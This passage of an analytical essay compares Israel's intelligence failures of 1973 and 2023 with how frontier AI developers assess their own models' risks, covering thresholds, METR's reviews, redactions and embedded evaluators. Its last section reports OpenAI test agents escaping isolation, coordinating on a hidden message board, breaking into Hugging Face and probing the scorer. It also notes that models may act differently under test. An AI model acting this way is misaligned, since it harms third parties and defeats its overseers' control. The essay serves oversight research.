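The reforms also did not oblige politicians to share what they knew with military intelligence. In 1977 Dayan, by then foreign minister, was meeting Sadat's emissary in Morocco. No one told Gazit, so he could not properly judge whether Egypt might go to war again. Meir had left Zeira similarly uninformed in 1973.

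### How the devil's advocate works

The best-known reform is the devil's advocate unit, which Israelis call *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for "the opposite is true". It is a small department whose officers look for the assumptions behind the research department's estimates and write papers arguing for different conclusions. They also examine scenarios that the main analysts consider unlikely. A colonel runs the unit and answers to the director of AMAN, so the head of research cannot suppress a paper that criticises his work.

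In 1973 such a unit could have collected the arguments of Keniezer and Siman-Tov and put them in front of Zeira, but it's less clear that it could have got them past him. A former deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post in 2026, argues that the unit's basic flaw is that its officers criticise an organisation whose director decides their promotions.

He describes other weaknesses too. The unit stayed small while the collection agencies grew enormously, so its officers had to rely mainly on finished summaries and look for errors in material that the research department had already selected and interpreted. Most of the natural candidates for the work are former senior intelligence officers who share the outlook they are supposed to challenge, and independent academics have no access to secret material. Bar adds that the unit had lost officers and rank by 2023.

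Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza had warned of much of this in a study in March 2023, seven months before the Hamas attack. AMAN's director strengthened the unit only after the attack.

Even a well-staffed devil's advocate unit has a credibility problem, because everyone knows its job is to disagree. Suppose the research department is right nine times out of ten. If the unit objects to every estimate, a minister learns nothing from an objection, and the chance that the estimate is wrong stays at 10%. If the unit objects to 60% of the wrong estimates and only 30% of the right ones, an objection raises that chance to about 18%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why such a unit needs to be able to agree. One head of the Israeli unit said in 2008 that there were not many cases in which its view had proved correct. He gave Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000 as an exception, since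 the main analysts had expected fighting to erupt on the border and the unit had predicted, mostly correctly, that Hezbollah would keep the border quiet.

In a sense the unit did its job in 2023, since its head reportedly wrote to senior commanders and politicians on 21 and 26 September to warn of a possible Hamas attack. The letters did not change the estimate. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* concludes that Israel had no effective institutional process for questioning its assumptions, despite having a unit for that purpose.

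### Thirty years of committees

Israeli governments and parliaments repeatedly reexamined the question. The 2004 Knesset committee listed a commission under Zamir in 1974, two committees under Aharon Yariv in the 1980s, an inter-service commission in 1987, a series of reports in the 1990s and a parliamentary review in 1994. It wrote that it had hardly any room left to disagree with its predecessors, and it also made its own proposals.

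The committee rejected the idea that any service should be the "national evaluator". It wanted a civilian body to take over some of AMAN's political work, and an intelligence secretary, with a staff, to serve the prime minister. According to Roll, former AMAN officers warned that these changes could do massive damage. The Meridor Committee, which reviewed Israel's security doctrine, also recommended an intelligence staff for the prime minister and cabinet. The Winograd Commission, which investigated the 2006 Lebanon war, instead advised AMAN to improve its political analysis for as long as no other body was available to take over that work.

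The Knesset committee was set up because AMAN and the Mossad had made the same mistake about Iraq. Before the American invasion in 2003, both judged, with a probability "approaching a certainty", that Iraq still had some chemical and biological weapons, along with scores of missiles that could reach Israel. The Mossad was wrong even though it had by then the research unit that the Agranat Commission had wanted for it. Oren points out that four American agencies made the same error.

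The episode does show one sign of progress. Although the services rated the chance that Saddam Hussein would use such weapons against Israel as generally low, the government told people to prepare sealed rooms and open their protective kits, vaccinated some 17,000 medical and security workers against smallpox, and called up thousands of reservists. On 5 October 1973, by contrast, ministers had relied on the regular army's high alert and left the reserves at home. The weapons did not exist, but the precautions could still have been sensible given what the ministers believed.

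### What the assessors believed about Hamas

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, roughly 5,000 fighters from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad broke through the barrier around the Gaza Strip. They killed around 1,200 people and abducted 252.

AMAN had no monopoly on assessing Gaza. It shared the analysis with the Shin Bet, though Roll notes that the shares may not have been equal, and the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry had their own research units. Yet the leading assessors and the politicians agreed that Hamas was hostile but cared most about ruling Gaza, and that fear of Israeli retaliation would keep it from starting a war.

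AMAN had believed much the same of Egypt and Syria in 1973. The commission gave three reasons for AMAN's error: its attachment to the Concept, its promise of a warning and its misreading of the reports. The belief in deterrence was not among them, which may be one reason it survived fifty years of teaching about the failure. An analyst could learn not to assume that an enemy would wait for bombers before attacking, and still assume that a weaker enemy would be afraid to attack.

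Government policy also relied on the belief that Hamas was deterred. Bar writes that the government allowed Qatar to send Hamas $30 million a month, and that Israel relied on its missile defences and a billion-dollar barrier to defeat any attack that the money did not prevent. According to Roll, the assessment of Hamas came to a considerable extent from political leaders, who also used Hamas's rule in Gaza as an argument against negotiating with the Palestinians. An agency that questioned whether Hamas was deterred was therefore also questioning the prime minister's strategy. Bar thinks that the intelligence services unconsciously censored themselves to remain relevant.

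The army published part of its internal review in February 2025. The review found that AMAN had believed that Hamas was deterred and that its leader, Yahya Sinwar, was seeking quiet. AMAN had information that contradicted this, some of it from the last hours before the attack, but did not use it to test the assumption. In May 2023 the southern command's intelligence officer had warned that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was devoting too little effort to Gaza. Israel had been giving priority to Lebanon and Iran for years, and the gap in Gaza coverage remained.

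The Shin Bet's review followed in March 2025. In it, the service admitted that it had largely failed to read the signs of an attack and had lacked sources inside the Gaza Strip for years. So the Shin Bet, as the second assessor, was short of evidence on Gaza much as AMAN was. With little new information, both were likely to fall back on the prevailing view.

### The Jericho Wall plan

Israel also had Hamas's invasion plan, which intelligence officers intercepted early in 2022 and called Jericho Wall. By then the services were collecting far more material than anyone could read. Bar describes how collectors had once sent analysts whatever seemed important but now put the material into a common pool for analysts to search. The plan went into the pool, but the right people did not look for it, since an analyst who is sure that Hamas will not invade has no reason to search for an invasion plan.

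One person did understand the plan, a 25-year-old non-commissioned officer who specialised in Hamas. She translated it and extracted indicators that should raise the alarm if Hamas began to carry it out. She repeatedly asked for a discussion. On 28 September 2023 her superiors agreed to hold one after the holidays, but Hamas attacked before then. Her case closely resembles that of Lieutenant Siman-Tov in 1973.

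In June 2026 Major General Roni Numa, whom the army had asked to investigate the handling of the plan, said he was amazed that serious people had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists. Ynetnews describes this as part of a longer decline, in which the services came to regard language and culture as old-fashioned skills and trusted technology and abstract models instead. If so, the broader cultural analysis that Kuperwasser described in 2007 had not lasted, or had never reached the desks that dealt with Gaza.

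Some warnings did reach the politicians. AMAN and the Shin Bet each issued two documents before the attack warning that the danger of war had grown, and in March 2023 AMAN updated its annual assessment for the first time in its history. According to Bar, the political leadership refused AMAN's request to brief the security cabinet and the Knesset's defence committee on the update. But these documents warned of a multi-front war coordinated by Iran, not a Hamas invasion from Gaza, and hardly any senior officer questioned the belief that Hamas was deterred.

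### Bar-Joseph's contrast

Uri Bar-Joseph, who blames the surprise of 1973 largely on Zeira, thinks the 2023 failure was different. He told Ynetnews that many people inside AMAN warned of the danger in 1973 but Zeira, its director, ignored them. In 2023, he says, most of the directorate was wrong along with its head, and he speaks of "intolerable conformity at the top of the military". He also thinks the services never studied the causes of the first failure in depth, and that the legacy of the war was "largely ceremonial".

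The contrast is probably too sharp. Most of AMAN's analysts in 1973 also believed that the Egyptian exercise was real, and the dissenters were mainly junior officers or people outside the research department. There were also dissenters in 2023, including the translator of the Hamas plan, the southern command's intelligence officer and the devil's advocate. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) names the treatment of such people as one cause of the failure.

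Roll's account of how 2023 differed from 1973 is easier to defend. In 1973 Israel had Zamir, a senior official who thought differently, and Marwan, an excellent source. In 2023 it had no such official or source, and nothing comparable to Marwan's last message arrived on the night of 6–7 October. About two hours before the attack, the Shin Bet noticed that many Israeli SIM cards had become active inside Gaza. Officials held several meetings about this but did not consider the possibility of a large-scale attack.

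Ynetnews observes that the two enemies also surprised Israel in opposite ways. In 1973 AMAN thought Sadat would have to aim for most of the Sinai, but he wanted only a narrow strip. In 2023 the assessors thought Hamas would attempt only a small raid, if it did anything, but it sent thousands of men. A rule to expect either less or more from the enemy would therefore have failed in one of the two cases.

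### What three assessors are worth

The earlier example of two assessors, one of whom usually copies the other, partly showed how much safety a country gains from a second or third assessor when they tend to make the same mistakes. There is also a general formula for this gain.

Suppose that several bodies each estimate the same thing, such as how strongly an enemy is deterred, and that their errors are equally large on average. Part of each body's error is specific to that body, as when an analyst misreads a report or trusts a bad source, and these errors partly cancel out when a minister averages the estimates. The rest comes from an assumption or a gap in evidence that all the bodies share, and averaging does not reduce it.

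Let *n* be the number of assessors and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. In statistical terms, if each error has a variance of 1, the variance of the average error is *r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*. With *m* fully independent assessors it would be 1 ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent assessors that the group is really worth:

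*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

A government with three assessment bodies whose judgments have a correlation of 0.8 gets the equivalent of 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.8) = 3 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.15, independent opinions.

| Assessors | Correlation of their errors | Worth in independent assessors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.67 |

Adding more assessment bodies of the same kind hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, independent ones, which is less than two assessors who think differently.

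Nobody has measured *r* for the Israeli services, and 0.8 is only an illustration. Ministers don't usually average estimates either, and the formula leaves out the benefit of a single dissenting paper, which can lead them to ask a question they would not otherwise have asked. But the formula does show a weakness of the reforms after 1973, which added assessors but did much less to make them independent. By 2023 AMAN and the Shin Bet both had poor sources in Gaza, and both served a government that already had a fixed view of Hamas.

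The October 2023 attack therefore shows that having several assessors is not enough to prevent surprise. It is weaker evidence against the pluralism the Agranat Commission proposed, because Israel never fully tried it. AMAN still had the largest analytic staff and led the yearly discussion of the national estimate, and the adviser's office had lapsed long before the attack.

The attack is also weak evidence of how often pluralism works, because the public may never hear about the times a second agency corrected the first and the government took precautions. Israel may have avoided other surprises since 1973 because the Mossad or the Shin Bet disagreed with AMAN. Roll also notes that after October 2023 the same services contributed to remarkable military successes, particularly in the north. It's impossible to know whether AMAN would have judged Hamas any worse without the other agencies.

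The Gaza border was also thinly defended, a problem that a better estimate alone could not have fixed. Bar puts the force there at about two reduced infantry brigades and one armoured battalion, while more than 40 per cent of the army's ground troops were in the West Bank. The reserve colonel Hanan Shai concludes that Israel must be able to defeat an attack even when warning fails. The commission had made the same point about 1973, when it criticised the army for having no proper plan to hold the line without its reserves. Roll accepts that Israel should depend less on strategic intelligence but thinks it is too early to give up on it.

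The former deputy foreign minister who criticised the devil's advocate unit wants a new national oversight body outside the defence establishment, with access to every agency's raw data. Its staff would include academics and psychologists who had not made their careers in the army. He warns that adding more bodies without such oversight could just increase the confusion. His proposal is an attempt to lower *r* in the formula, but it would do so only if the new body hired people with different assumptions, and the body would still report to politicians who might prefer the old ones.

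### The inquiry Israel has not yet held

Meir's government appointed a state commission less than a month after the fighting stopped. More than three years after the Hamas attack, Israel still had no state commission to investigate it. Benjamin Netanyahu, who was prime minister in October 2023, argued that such a commission would be politically biased and proposed a commission appointed by politicians instead. In July 2026 his government told the High Court that it should not order a state commission before the coming election.

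The army's reviews cannot fill the gap. They cover operations, intelligence and command, but according to *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* (Benson, 2026), they did not examine the political leadership's decisions. They therefore leave out the policy towards Hamas, which may have been the most important thing the assessors had in common.

The October 2026 election changed the majority in the Knesset, which voted 65 to 50 on 25 November for a bill to create a state commission. Karmel's *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* reports that the five members would examine events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026, a much longer period than the few weeks the cabinet asked Agranat to examine. They would have to publish an interim report within a year. The vote was preliminary, and the bill must pass three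 more readings, according to Arab News' *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu*. The commission's recommendations would not bind the government.

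## Who assesses the risks of frontier AI models today?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are the main assessors of their own models' dangers. A model might help somebody build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It might also work against the people who run it, or speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. In the United States and the European Union, a developer can release a model without a government agency's approval.

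### From the safety framework to the release

A developer usually goes through six steps:

1. It writes a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it will look for and how it will respond to them.
2. It sets capability thresholds. Each describes an ability, such as helping to design a new biological weapon, that would call for stronger protection.
3. It tests the new model, mostly with its own staff, and may let outsiders run some tests.
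4. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and how much risk remains.
5. It decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards.
6. It publishes a system card, a report on its tests and risk judgements.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed these steps with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company gives its judgement on four dangers in the summary of the model's *System Card* (2026).

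| Danger | Anthropic's judgement | Outside check cited with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Can help with known weapons (CB-1), but not with new ones (CB-2) | None |
| Faster AI research | Far from replacing Anthropic's researchers; AI has not doubled the pace of development | "External testing", with consistent findings |
| A model working against its operators | Risk of catastrophe is "low" | None; refers to Anthropic's own August risk report |
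| Hacking | No sign that it can develop new methods of attack | None |

Anthropic made all four judgements itself and cites outside testing for only one of them. Calling that testing "consistent" with the judgement is a modest claim, because even a test that could not have shown the judgement to be wrong would be consistent with it. Anthropic also chose the safeguards, giving Opus 5.5 the same biological protections as two of its earlier models and temporarily making its misuse filters stricter than usual.

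### Who decides when a model has crossed a threshold?

A threshold restrains a developer only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. The card for Anthropic's next major model shows that this is difficult with CB-2, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company released the model on 9 November in a general version, Fable 5.2, and a less restricted one, Mythos 5.2.

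The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of specialists used the model on research scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

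Mowshowitz agrees with this conclusion but asks what score would have changed it. If nobody sets that score in advance, each model can do somewhat better than the last and the developer can still judge that it falls short.

Anthropic can also change the threshold. CB-2 once covered models that could significantly help people trying to make such weapons. Under the newer wording, a model has to substitute for scarce human expertise, which thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls strictly harder to reach. He notes that Anthropic's policy correctly calls the change a revision, while its system card calls it a clarification. A developer can have good reasons to rewrite a threshold, since it learns from each round of tests what it should have been measuring. Anthropic was also open about making changes, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for new weapons and for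 automated AI research. But when a company rewrites a test it has to pass, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new threshold is better or just more convenient for the company.

Anthropic expresses its overall risk ratings in words, and it raised two of them in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of a model working against its operators from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also retroactively raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after finding that a gap in its filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It had therefore based the earlier rating on better protection than it had. Outsiders who read the rating during those months could not have known about the gap.

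### Had AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

The threshold for AI research sounds much easier to check. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic will reach it when its AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Whether the pace has doubled therefore affects what the company has to do.

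METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments, has checked Anthropic's claims about this danger twice. In its first review, published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low. The case relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it.

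METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the argument Anthropic published.

For the second review, METR was allowed to read a private version of Anthropic's August report. The public version acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but said it had less than doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative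 than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report in August would have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. They learned that Anthropic itself was unsure only because METR, an outside reviewer, had access to the private version.

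### How METR measured the speed-up

Alongside the review, METR published a study of whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its main measure was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It included models Anthropic had never released, and dated them by the day most employees could start using them.

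Scores for Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it's uncertain how well the findings carry over to more complex work.

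METR was confident that a faster increase in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight. They also measure employees' productivity rather than the overall acceleration, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result.

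Careful analysts could disagree about whether the threshold has been met. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a doubling, so other causes don't count. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. For AI alone to double the pace at that 80% share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times, which is above METR's central estimate but well within its confidence interval. The calculation assumes that one can add the effects of different causes, and the 80% is itself a guess.

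Anthropic itself decided whether the model had crossed the threshold. In the Mythos 5.2 card, published four days after METR's report, it wrote that its own use of the model did not double the pace of its research. According to Mowshowitz, the card's best estimate was 1.88 times the earlier pace, and 32 of 100 repeated calculations gave 2 or more. He argues that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling given those numbers and should have treated the threshold as crossed. He reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had read her colleagues' report the same way.

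The next day, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files with the US regulator before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects a certain acceleration, and Anthropic said it had based its decision on what it expected from future models. Strictly speaking, this is compatible with the statement in the card, which was about the current model, but people who read only the card would have thought that the threshold had not been met.

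### What outside evaluators may see and publish

METR's study was unusually thorough for an outside assessment but had the usual limits. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

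METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text. METR writes that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, so readers know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

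Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In remarks reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The danger of speeding up other companies is a serious reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason not to show it in confidence to a government body or a second evaluator, who could check METR's reading of it.

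Evaluators may also hold back without a formal redaction. METR explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with several companies, that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, though it stood by its conclusions. A reader of the report pointed out a footnote in which METR acknowledged that companies could leave the process at any time without an announcement. This gives an evaluator a reason to choose its disputes carefully.

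Financial dependence on developers is less of a problem with METR, which relies on them mainly for access to their models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though developers let it use their models for free.

Even METR's own tests may rely on the developer's figures. For the Mythos 5.2 card, METR assessed an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR thought this version was unlikely to be able to automate Anthropic's research completely. The evidence it listed included results reported by Anthropic, such as the model's success on an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of academic work.

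Two government bodies also test models: the AI Security Institute, part of the UK's science ministry, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. They can draw on their governments' expertise in weapons and hacking, much of which is secret. Both began testing models before release under voluntary agreements, so the developer decided which version they got and for how long. When they jointly tested an Anthropic model in autumn 2024, they cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. They publish some of their results, and developers give their own summaries of others in system cards.

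Late access limits even good testers. Until recently, outsiders often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who run them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is not enough. It points out that a company's own staff may use a model long before the public does, and that some of the worst accidents could happen then. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by questioning the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

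### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to bringing in outside evaluators with much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised to do the same. A month later, Anthropic had largely kept its promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on these terms.

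CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, who get company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. Anthropic would probably have found it harder to redact so much of the November study under these terms. McCandlish says that study was a separate project that began well before they took effect.

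UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. The need for consent matters because the Opus 5.5 card cites no outside check for its judgement on biological weapons.

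Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in large banks. The comparison is accurate about daily access, but banks must admit their inspectors by law, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

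thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Each evaluator gets what OpenAI thinks its task requires, which is less than an employee's access. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still go further.

The terms differ quite a lot, as a comparison of three arrangements shows. In all of them, the developer decided whether to grant access.

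| Arrangement | Access | People and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of Anthropic's research | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Main conclusions freely; Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| METR inside Anthropic | Close to that of an employee | Six staff, since October | No approval needed; redactions only in set categories |
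| Apollo inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Six staff for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives its findings some protection. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a result is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

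### What laws and pledges require

OpenAI presents its agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which it signed in September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its pledge would be embarrassed but not penalized.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still assess their own models first, but they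 can no longer lawfully prevent the Commission from assessing them too.

American states have mostly required developers to publish what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework without anyone noticing, but the company still decides what the framework contains.

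Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits, but only from 2028. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should do such work. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct by auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state license private bodies to certify models, and that developers of certified models receive some protection from lawsuits. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

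It isn't clear what an auditor would check. An accountant compares a company's books with settled rules, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that AI safety has no such rules yet. Companies seldom make structured claims about risk that somebody could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of its behaviour because training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra therefore wants developers to publish their evidence, so that researchers can work out standards before auditors apply them.

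The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold supports her. The question of whether the pace of work had doubled was fairly concrete, and METR had eleven weeks and a lot of internal data. It still couldn't tell whether the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. An auditor who only had to confirm that Anthropic followed its own policy would have had an easier job, but might have approved both the card's answer and the different one given to investors a day later.

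### Mandate, analysts and evidence

An organization can monopolize assessment by controlling the mandate, the analysts or the evidence. AMAN controlled each of these to a different degree, as do the developers of frontier AI models.

Developers hold most of the mandate to assess the risks of their models. They define the thresholds, make the assessment that counts at release, and decide whether to release the model. In Europe, this mandate is no longer exclusive because the Commission has new powers. Elsewhere, an evaluator may disagree publicly, as METR did, but the developer does not have to change its decision.

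AI companies have no monopoly on analysts, since METR, Apollo, SecureBio and the government institutes employ people who can write a competing assessment. But these outside analysts are very few for the amount of work. Anthropic's August risk report alone runs to 186 pages, and the company published at least two new system cards in the three months after it.

Developers' control of the evidence is the strongest of the three. For AMAN it was the weakest, since the Mossad had its own agents and Meir had her own diplomatic contacts. Anyone can test a model once it is public, but outsiders can see how it was trained, what the developer's staff use it for and what the next model can do only if the developer gives them access.

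Readers of METR's study who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The scores of newer, unreleased models made a lasting acceleration seem more likely, and outsiders learned this because Anthropic had agreed to share those scores.

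## Does the 1973 case apply to developers who assess their own models?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between AMAN's monopoly and AI developers' assessments of their own models, so any lesson is an inference from the two records. A few works come close. *Intelligence Community Failures*, an unsigned web page about checks on AI systems, uses the 1973 surprise to argue that several layers of checking can fail together if they share an assumption. It discusses AI systems that check one another's work, not companies that assess their own products. Its claim that all Israeli intelligence bodies shared the Concept is also overstated, because the head of naval intelligence expected war. *The Tenth Man*, a chapter in a popular book on AI, opens with the Israeli high command's failure to question its own conclusion. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026),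 a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency likens that summer's AI incidents to the warnings before the September 11 attacks, the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown, but does not mention 1973.

The summer's incidents are the best available test of the comparison, because they show what developers noticed about their own models and when.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

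In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It meant to keep the agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) off the internet and isolated from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass their tests.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July but, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

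OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents caused an outage. The people in charge of the incident did not know about the message board. They closed the gaps they had found, and the tests resumed.

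In 1973 Keniezer, Luntz and Siman-Tov each had part of the case for expecting war, but they did not see one another's work. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position. But there is no sign that a senior person at OpenAI heard the whole case and dismissed it, as Zeira did. The episode is more like that of the Mossad telegrams on Syria, which never reached Meir because everyone assumed someone else had sent them.

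OpenAI then invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. In its summary, OpenAI calls the search for solutions a primary driver, although it also describes the agents' efforts to satisfy the scorer. The difference matters because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

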